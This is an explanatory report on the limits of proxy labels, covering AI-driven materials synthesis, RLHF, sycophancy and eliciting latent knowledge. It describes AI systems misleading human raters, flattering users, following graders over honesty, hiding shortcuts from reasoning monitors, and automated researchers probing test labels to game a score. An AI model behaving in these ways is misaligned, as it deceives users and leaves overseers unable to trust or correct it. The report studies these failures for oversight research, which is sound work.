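Chemists can calculate approximately whether a proposed crystal would be stable or break down into other compounds, and machine learning has made these calculations fast enough to screen enormous numbers of candidates. Google DeepMind's GNoME project has predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals. But a stable crystal may still be hard to make, and *From prediction to realization* notes that researchers had made only several hundred of the millions of structures that AI had predicted to be stable.

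Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, tried to speed up this step with the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The lab used models trained on published recipes to choose which powders to mix and how hot to bake them. Robots mixed and baked the powders, then measured how the product scattered X-rays. Other models identified the product from the X-ray pattern. If less than half of it was the intended compound, the system planned a new recipe based on its earlier results. According to Chemistry World (2024), the original paper reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

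Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the published X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The data covered 43 products, including two that people had helped to make and seven that fell below the 50% threshold. In the 36 that the original paper counted as full successes, they found four kinds of error, and some products had more than one.

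| Error | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fitted the X-ray data very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the analysis was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were in the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The compound was already in the standard database | 3 |

The most common error is to mistake a known disordered material for an unknown ordered one. In many crystals, two kinds of metal atom are scattered at random over the same set of positions. Calculations of stability cannot easily represent a position that may hold either magnesium or nickel, so the databases contain versions in which every atom has a fixed place.

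One of the targets, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how this happens. If its magnesium and nickel atoms had been in the predicted order, the X-ray pattern would have had an additional peak at about 21 degrees. The peak was absent, and the pattern matched a mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists have studied for years. Five other products were probably variants of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

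The predicted crystals were all ordered, and the A-Lab's automated analysis looked for those same crystals in the X-ray data, so it could not correct the predictions' failure to consider disordered ones. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material must also show that known materials do not fit the data equally well. The robots made and measured real powders, but the researchers relied on a model to interpret the measurements, and its errors favored the result they hoped for.

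Gerbrand Ceder, one of the laboratory's leaders, replied in December 2023 that additional data confirmed the compounds. He granted that a person could do a better analysis, and explained that the purpose had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. A formal correction followed, which Helix dates to January 2026. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, state that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They analyzed the X-ray patterns again by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, with the other four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected success rate is 36 of 57, or 63%. (These are not the same 36 products that the critics counted.)

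The correction drops the claim of discovery but keeps the claim that the laboratory usually made its intended targets. It can keep the second claim partly because the corrected paper counts a partially disordered version of a target as a success. That standard is reasonable for judging whether robots can follow and improve recipes, and the system did find better recipes for nine targets, including six that it had at first failed to make at all. The standard is less suitable for judging whether the calculations correctly predicted new crystals, because often only the arrangement of the atoms would have been new.

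One of the failures is also an example of the selection effect. The compound YbMoO₄ was on the list of targets because the calculations rated it as stable. Szymanski and colleagues traced this rating to a poor setting in the database that made a competing compound look less stable than it is, so no recipe could have fixed the problem.

*Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) discusses a similar difficulty with disorder in another laboratory's work. The showcase prediction of MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystals, was the ordered compound TaCr₂O₆. Chemists made a sample with the same composition, but it was disordered.

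### Designs whose value takes years to show

Binding suits machine learning partly because it is easy to test. A laboratory can make and test 30 proteins for each target, so it doesn't matter much that most fail. A few kinds of design, such as proofs and computer programs, can have automatic checks that are even easier to run.

Besides binding to its target, a medicine has to reach the right tissue, do something useful there, avoid harming the patient and keep working, so Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* describes binder design as representative of the early parts of drug design. A sticky protein can attach to many things besides its target, so a binding test may not show that a protein is selective. Some of the tests in Anthropic's study therefore included an unrelated protein as a control. The researchers tested 233 binders on the mouse version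 of their target, and 130 attached to that too, which would make later animal experiments easier, but none of these tests show what the designs would do in a person.

Binding is therefore a proxy label for a drug's effect in patients, and the selection effect can recur. A company that picks the tightest binder out of thousands has measured the binding accurately, but the gap between binding and benefit acts like the error e in the example. The company can't correct for this gap by testing the top 30 molecules in patients, because a clinical trial takes years and exposes people to risk, and the company may be able to afford only one or two. The records are also selectively labeled, since nobody learns how a rejected molecule would have done in a trial.

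Materials can have the same problem. An X-ray measurement takes minutes, but finding out whether a battery material still holds its charge after ten years takes ten years. Engineers shorten the wait by testing samples at high temperatures, assuming that heat speeds up the same kinds of decay that occur in normal use. Experience with older materials supports this assumption for similar materials, but less so for a material chosen because it is unlike them. If the assumption is wrong for the new material, engineers may not find out until the batteries have been in use for years.

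## Language models trained on human ratings

Writing a chatbot reply is an open-ended design problem, since there are many good ways to explain a lease or plan a week of meals. No laboratory can test a reply, but a person can read and judge one in minutes, whereas testing a battery takes years. Developers use these judgments as labels, so the model learns to write what people approved of when they had little time and perhaps little knowledge of the subject.

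### From comparisons to a reward

Developers usually start with a language model trained on a large body of text and on examples of good replies. They then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

1. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score that predicts which one people will pick.
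3. The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model can move from its starting point.

The second step is ordinary supervised learning with people's choices as labels. It commonly uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

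1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the reward model gives two replies equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training sets the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If people prefer a false reply to a true one 60% of the time, a perfectly trained reward model gives the false reply the higher score.

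The reward model is needed because the third step requires far more ratings than people could supply at a reasonable cost. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, therefore distinguish three quantities: whether a reply is correct, whether a person with a few minutes to judge it would approve it, and the reward model's estimate of that approval. Training against any learned score tends to find cases that the score overrates, as it does with proteins. People can notice and reject a bad reply that fools only the reward model, but one that also fools people is harder to catch because it can fool the developers who check the finished model.

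### Approval and correctness in a small example

Suppose half of a model's replies are correct and half are persuasive, and the two traits are independent. Hurried raters pick the correct reply 55% of the time when two replies differ only in correctness, and the persuasive reply 75% of the time when they differ only in persuasiveness. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, being correct then adds 0.2 points to a reply's score, and being persuasive adds 1.1.

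*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the standard result that ideal training in the third step multiplies each reply's probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the reply's score, and β measures how strongly training favors high scores. In the example, each unit of β multiplies the odds that a reply is correct by 1.22 and the odds that it is persuasive by 3.

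| Strength of training (β) | Correct replies | Persuasive replies | Raters prefer the new model's reply to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 75% | 56% |
| 2 | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | 69% | 99% | 63% |

A developer who watches only the last column sees steady improvement, and some of it is real. But wrong replies also become harder to recognize, with 90% of them persuasive at β = 2, up from 50%. This is also a favorable case, because it assumes that the model can produce more correct replies when training favors them. On questions beyond the model's ability, all of the gain in approval would have to come from persuasion.

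### An experiment with human raters

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two models that were small by 2024 standards. One answered two-choice questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answers. The other wrote short programs. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could compare people's judgments with the truth before and after RLHF.

The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per story question, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. Raters earned a bonus for correct verdicts. For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on ratings of similar answers. For the programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest of about 34 tests. This reward correlated more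 closely with the students' verdicts (0.59) than the full set of tests did (0.49).

| | Stories, general reward | Stories, specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

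Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the specific reward, raters did worse than chance. The trained story model supported wrong answers with invented or selective quotations and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the original sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the few tests raters thought to try. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full test suite and every test the rater wrote, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full suite but failed the rater's first test.

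Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, according to a language model they used as a judge. The reward models were not given the stories. Neither the model answering the questions nor the reward model could therefore learn to favor correct answers, but the reward model could still favor arguments that sounded right. The code also truncated roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

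Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer language model that had room to reason, and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. When they truncated the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved. They did not repeat the human ratings, the specific reward or the programming experiment.

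Raters in the original experiment approved more wrong answers after the models were trained, and the critique does not dispute that measurement. But the setup had no way to reward correct answers, so the result probably overstates what happens when developers give models the documents they need. Wen and colleagues' own check also suggests this, since models trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled raters far less when they were wrong.

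Other evidence suggests the effect extends beyond one faulty experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of replies with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a test about selling products, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

### Sycophancy

Raters may prefer a sycophantic reply, which agrees with what the user seems to believe even when the belief is false, to a correct one. Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief in 20% of its replies, and raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correction 60% of the time. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The share of agreeing replies rises to 27% at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the raters' preference is a systematic error.

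Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models have this bias. They added a user's mistaken guess, or an objection to a correct answer, to factual questions. For each resulting prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. Optimizing for ratings can therefore improve honesty on most questions while making it worse on a large minority.

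Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. It would apply directly to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot, where users always rate answers to their own questions.

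### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

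OpenAI initially judged that several changes had each looked beneficial but together made the model sycophantic. These included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. For example, if the main reward scores a correction half a point above agreement, and user ratings score agreement one point above a correction, agreement gets the higher total score once user ratings have more than half the weight of the main reward.

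OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it trusted the users' response and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial users were not an independent check, because the new reward had trained the model to obtain something close to their approval.

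The OpenAI case is stronger evidence than the 2024 experiment that the problem can occur in a real product, and Chandna and colleagues also accept that it has happened when companies optimize for user feedback. But the case is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report the effect of removing only the thumbs reward.

### Models that follow their grader

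Sycophancy is a response to one preference that raters have. A model could instead learn the more general strategy of considering what its grader probably wants and doing that, which is called reward-seeking. Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

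*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They ran this experiment on an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 model from the same training run.

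| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader's supposed preferences about programming style, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. Beliefs about what users or company leaders wanted did not gain influence in the same way.

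The training run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these versions are not the o3 that customers used. The later version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it behave better. That is hardly reassuring, since its honesty then depended on what it believed about the grader. The grader was also an automated process, so replacing human raters with programs would not remove the problem.

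Højmark and colleagues suggest that the tendency grows because following the grader is rewarded in many different tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could test this explanation.

### Training on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives evaluators another way to notice misconduct. For example, a model may write that it will make a failing test pass by changing the test. But written reasoning doesn't expose every case. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 acted to please the grader in 39% to 42% of cases but discussed the grader in only 30% to 32%.

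Using a model's written reasoning as a training signal can destroy its value as evidence. In October 2026, Google published an analysis of an existing training run in which the model's written reasoning could affect its reward. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

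Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, so the model did not take fewer of them. If those signs track the true number, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The much larger fall in vocabulary suggests that the model wrote less about each shortcut, or stopped discussing ones it did not take. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so training on the reasoning probably caused the decline.

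Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains the incentive. Suppose that success earns 1 point and that a monitor deducts 2 points when it detects a shortcut. An honest attempt succeeds half the time, while a shortcut always succeeds. If the monitor detects 60% of the shortcuts that a model discusses openly and 10% of the silent ones, the average rewards are

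- honest attempt: 0.5
- open shortcut: 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2
- silent shortcut: 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8

Training favors silent shortcuts unless the monitor detects more than a quarter of them. Better monitors help, but Baum points out that more training can make a model better at evading them.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. How reassuring this result is depends on how cheating was measured. A test that checks what a model did can detect shortcuts the model didn't mention, but a test that relies on what the model wrote could show an improvement even if those shortcuts became more common.

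### Better-informed raters

Giving raters more time and information addresses the cause of the problem. If the raters in the small example could recognize the correct reply 75% of the time instead of 55%, correctness would improve as fast as persuasiveness, and both would reach 90% at β = 2. The closest real evidence comes from Chandna and colleagues' repeated experiment, where showing the full story to both the language model and the reward model made a large difference to accuracy, although the judge was a reward model and not a person.

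Careful labels cost more, and they are still judgments. The answer key for the story questions came from three to five people who read without a time limit. Their agreement is convincing because the story contains the answer and an ordinary reader can find it. More time would help much less when the rater is weaker than the model, as with a proof the rater can't follow.

Giving raters more information also doesn't remove their preference for being agreed with. An expert is more likely than the user to recognize the user's false belief, but may still choose the reply with the kinder tone. Expert judgment also helps only if the company acts on it. Some skilled testers at OpenAI had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but the company gave more weight to users' approval.

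### Criticism from other models

A second model, the critic, can point out errors so that the rater only has to check a specific objection. Suppose a rater working alone rejects 30 of 100 wrong replies. The critic identifies the error in 80 of the 100, and the rater accepts the criticism in 72 cases, more than twice as many as before. The critic also raises false objections to 30 of 100 correct replies, and the rater wrongly accepts 10 of them. The result depends on how well the rater can tell sound objections from false ones.

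Critics need testing on the kind of error that training produces. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of AI assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It recognized flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, with an AUROC of 0.993, but it did little better than chance on the errors of their own RLHF model. A critic that does well on planted mistakes could likewise miss the ones that arise from RLHF.

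A critic that reads another model's reasoning can help a person find shortcuts, but Google's 2026 figures suggest that the reasoning becomes less informative once it affects the model's reward. If the critic is itself rewarded when the rater accepts its criticism, it has the same incentive to be persuasive as the model it criticizes.

### Written rubrics as rewards

A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. For a medical question, a reply might earn three points for naming the symptoms that need urgent care and lose four for giving false reassurance. A language model usually checks the reply against each criterion, and the total becomes the reward. The standard is explicit, and a rater's preference for a confident tone no longer counts unless someone adds it to the list.

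Shapira and colleagues propose to remedy sycophancy by subtracting a fixed number of points from a reply's score whenever it agrees with a user's false belief. In the earlier example, the raters' 60% preference is worth about 0.41 points, so subtracting 0.41 would keep agreement at its original 20% however hard the developer trained. They prove that this is the smallest change to training that prevents an increase in agreement, but they have not tested it in a full training run. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program chose the best of several replies.

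The penalty requires someone to decide which beliefs are false and a detector to recognize agreement. Agreement can be implicit, as when a reply selects only the facts that support the user's view. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. A written standard is also useless if nobody measures compliance. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update.

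The choice of items matters just as much. The reward for programs in the 2024 experiment was in effect a rubric with two items, the two easiest tests, and the model learned to pass easy tests. Training on all roughly 34 tests would have been far safer, and people without a time limit had already written them. When a user asks whether to leave a marriage, someone can list a few things that a good reply should mention, but nobody knows how to write a rubric as thorough as the full set of tests.

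## Training a model on questions its supervisors cannot answer

No available person can judge the answers to some questions, even with more time and a better rubric. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a million lines of complicated code that no engineer can reliably label as safe or dangerous. The model that wrote the code may still contain the information needed to label it, since writing working code seems to require some representation of what the code does. The difficulty is getting the model to report that information when nobody can check the report.

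### The guarded vault

The Alignment Research Center named this problem eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains it with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI operates the vault's many devices, and people watch the room through a camera. A part of the AI called the predictor predicts what the camera will show after a proposed sequence of actions. The AI then carries out the actions whose predicted footage people would like best.

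Some of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera still shows it in place, and the AI would rate this as highly as keeping the diamond safe. But the predictor must have accounted for the tampering to predict the footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train an additional output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

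People can label only the cases they understand, such as those where a thief visibly covers the camera. At least two kinds of reporter fit these labels. A direct translator converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
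|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond is there | There | There |
| Open theft | Diamond is gone | Gone | Gone |
| Obvious tampering and theft | Diamond is gone | Gone | Gone |
| Hidden tampering and theft | Diamond is there | Gone | There |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which nobody can label correctly. They have the same loss on the other rows, so a held-out test would not distinguish them either.

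Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and hidden tampering fools them in 20. The direct translator disagrees with 20 labels and the human simulator with none, so training favors the simulator. The earlier result that a flexible model approaches the average recorded label also applies here, where the labels record a supervisor's beliefs.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the supervisor makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that earns the highest possible reward will report the supervisor's opinion instead of its own best estimate. If the supervisor makes no mistakes during training but would make some later, a method that treats all equally successful models alike may still produce a model that reports the supervisor's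 opinion.

The second theorem shows what may happen, but not how often. Real training finds some solutions more easily than others, and Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that direct translation would be the natural one, because the predictor has already done most of the computation needed to answer. On the other hand, a language model trained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting what people would say. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

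Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which may not be true. The vault's predictor might track what is at each position in space and have no single variable for the diamond. Translating its calculations into an answer about the diamond would then be harder than reading off a value.

### Learning from a weaker model

Researchers cannot yet run the vault experiment with an AI that surpasses people at everything. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a substitute in which a small language model stands in for the human supervisor and a large one stands in for the more capable AI. The small model is often wrong, but the researchers know the correct answers. Their procedure, weak-to-strong training, has four steps.

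1. Train the weak model on correct labels and measure its accuracy.
2. Use the weak model to label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Train the strong model on those labels and measure its accuracy against the correct answers.
4. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, which shows how well it could have done.

The performance gap recovered is

(result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

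If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on its labels 72%, and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the score is 12/20, or 0.6. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor.

This calculation requires the correct answers. Suppose a developer had only the weak model's labels for a set of yes-or-no questions and tested models against those. A perfect imitator of the weak model would match 100% of the labels. The model that is right 72% of the time would match at most 88%, because to be 12 points more accurate it must answer differently from the weak model on at least 12% of the questions. A model that was always right would match only the 60% of labels that are correct. The test would therefore give the highest score to the least accurate of the three models.

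Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and the task of predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. Strong models nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On the language tasks, the largest ones often recovered more than half of the gap. With the weakest supervisor they typically recovered about a quarter, but this rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded the strong model for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, strong models trained by the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. On predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how companies train chatbots, strong models usually recovered only about 10%.

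A student can outperform its only teacher because training is short in practice and some of the teacher's mistakes seem hard to reproduce, so they do less harm than errors with an easily learned pattern. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, the student would learn to copy the teacher exactly. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Training for longer could reduce accuracy. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15% of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, tracing the main limits to the quality of the teacher and to overfitting to its labels.

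Later work has raised the scores. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on small open models. Two people spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap on a chat preference task. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as automated researchers, then recovered 97% in five days. One method they found, which scored 0.78, alternates between estimating the weak model's error rates and estimating the correct labels, much as Dawid and Skene did for human raters.

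The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on math and 47% on coding, though they had not developed it for those tasks. Their second-best recovered 75% on math but made coding worse. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the same experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe also trying the error-rate method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their simple way of reading the model's preferences was at fault, and they tested only one method at that scale.

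The 97% figure is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were tuning their methods on the test. Some also changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which reveals the correct label. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The math and coding scores are better evidence, although the researchers adjusted some settings for those tasks too.

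### Training only on easy questions

A developer can leave hard questions out of training instead of accepting wrong labels on them. Easy-to-hard training uses only questions that people can answer reliably, in the hope that the model will apply the same standard of correctness to the hard ones. This was the first strategy Christiano and colleagues considered for the vault.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this on school and college questions in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. In one comparison, they trained a model on high school science and math questions and then tested it on college-level ones. Their score resembles the performance gap recovered, but its baseline is the strong model's accuracy without any training on the task. If that baseline is 50%, and accuracy is 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones,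 the score is 8/10, or 0.8.

Most scores were between 0.7 and 1 across four datasets and seven measures of difficulty. Easy questions could even be the better training data, because people label them more cheaply and with fewer mistakes. Performance showed signs of declining when the gap in difficulty was large.

These results are encouraging about a model's ability to apply what it already knows, but they give little information about the vault problem. People know the answers to college questions too, so a model that reports the truth and a model that reports what a well-informed person would say would both do well on this test.

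### Training without labels

Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for the truth in a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

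The method turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the activations for each. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the final word no longer separates them. A probe, here a simple formula with adjustable numbers, then converts each set of activations into a probability that the text is true. If p₊ is the probability for "Yes" and p₋ the probability for "No", the loss for one question is

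[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The squared difference penalizes probabilities that do not add up to 1. The other term penalizes uncertain probabilities, because without it the probe could reach zero loss by assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues tried to mislead one model by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall.

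Truth is not the only thing that reverses when a statement is negated. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss. Let h be 1 if someone called Alice would answer yes and 0 if Alice would answer no. Set p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The two parts of the loss are then

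[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0 and min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The total loss is zero no matter how often Alice is wrong. Replacing Alice with the supervisor gives the human simulator, so the human simulator does as well on this loss as the direct translator.

The proof shows that such solutions exist but doesn't show that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at judging whether reviews were positive fell to chance, and many had learned to detect the random word. When the prompts described Alice as an expert and included a randomly chosen opinion from her, the probes learned to detect her opinion.

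The loss also stays the same if p₊ and p₋ trade places, so a probe that is right 80% of the time has the same loss as its reversed version, which is wrong 80% of the time. In their main results, Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to choose between the two versions. The automated researchers instead chose the version that agreed more often with the weak model's labels. A method that combined contrast-consistent search with further training recovered 93% of the gap on the chat task, so the search can still be useful alongside another source of information.

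Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a complete set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. Their method also penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one math problem as correct, so it requires more than consistency between a statement and its negation. Models trained on these labels judged math solutions and common misconceptions as well as models trained on correct labels. In a larger test, they used the method to train the reward model for a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, though it did worse on math and coding.

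They also designed a task that the method should fail. The model was asked which of two poems was better, without being told that the correct answer was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits both outcomes. It treats coherence as a preference for behavior to which the original model already assigns high probability. This preference helps when the developer wants a concept the model has learned well, which an idiosyncratic taste for poems about the sun is not.

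### Stress tests in 2026

The standard benchmarks may be unusually easy for these methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with three difficulties that real applications are likely to have: features more prominent than the truth, unbalanced training data, and questions with no answer.

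The experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which had to judge statements without writing out any reasoning. The methods included contrast-consistent search and a simpler probe that uses the direction in which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ most. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, sees those labels in its next prompt, and labels again. Easy-to-hard training fitted a probe to simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. Other experiments combined easy-to-hard training with unsupervised training, or averaged large ensembles of probes.

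**Prominent features.** Each question in one dataset gave a correct and an incorrect solution to a grade-school math problem, and the model had to pick the correct one. The researchers then added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one solution, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, so the damage seems to depend on how prominent the feature is to the model.

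Features that occurred naturally in the data also caused errors. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, every method except some ensembles gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the prompt asked whether comments on news sites were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the comments' toxicity about as closely as their explicitness, or more closely.

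**Unbalanced data.** A developer who wants to detect rare sabotage will have mostly harmless examples. This imbalance could matter because of the normalization step in contrast-consistent search. If every claim in the training data is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so subtracting each group's average removes information about truth along with information about the final word. The probes did much worse when all the training solutions were correct. But when all of them were incorrect, which should cause the same problem in reverse, the probes did at least as well as with balanced data, so this explanation is incomplete.

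A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method had an AUROC above 0.75 except easy-to-hard training, which reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Easy-to-hard training never trains on the command sequences, so their balance cannot affect it. Imbalance explains only part of the low scores. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Canavan and colleagues (March 2026), notes that performance was already low on balanced data, partly because of features such as length.

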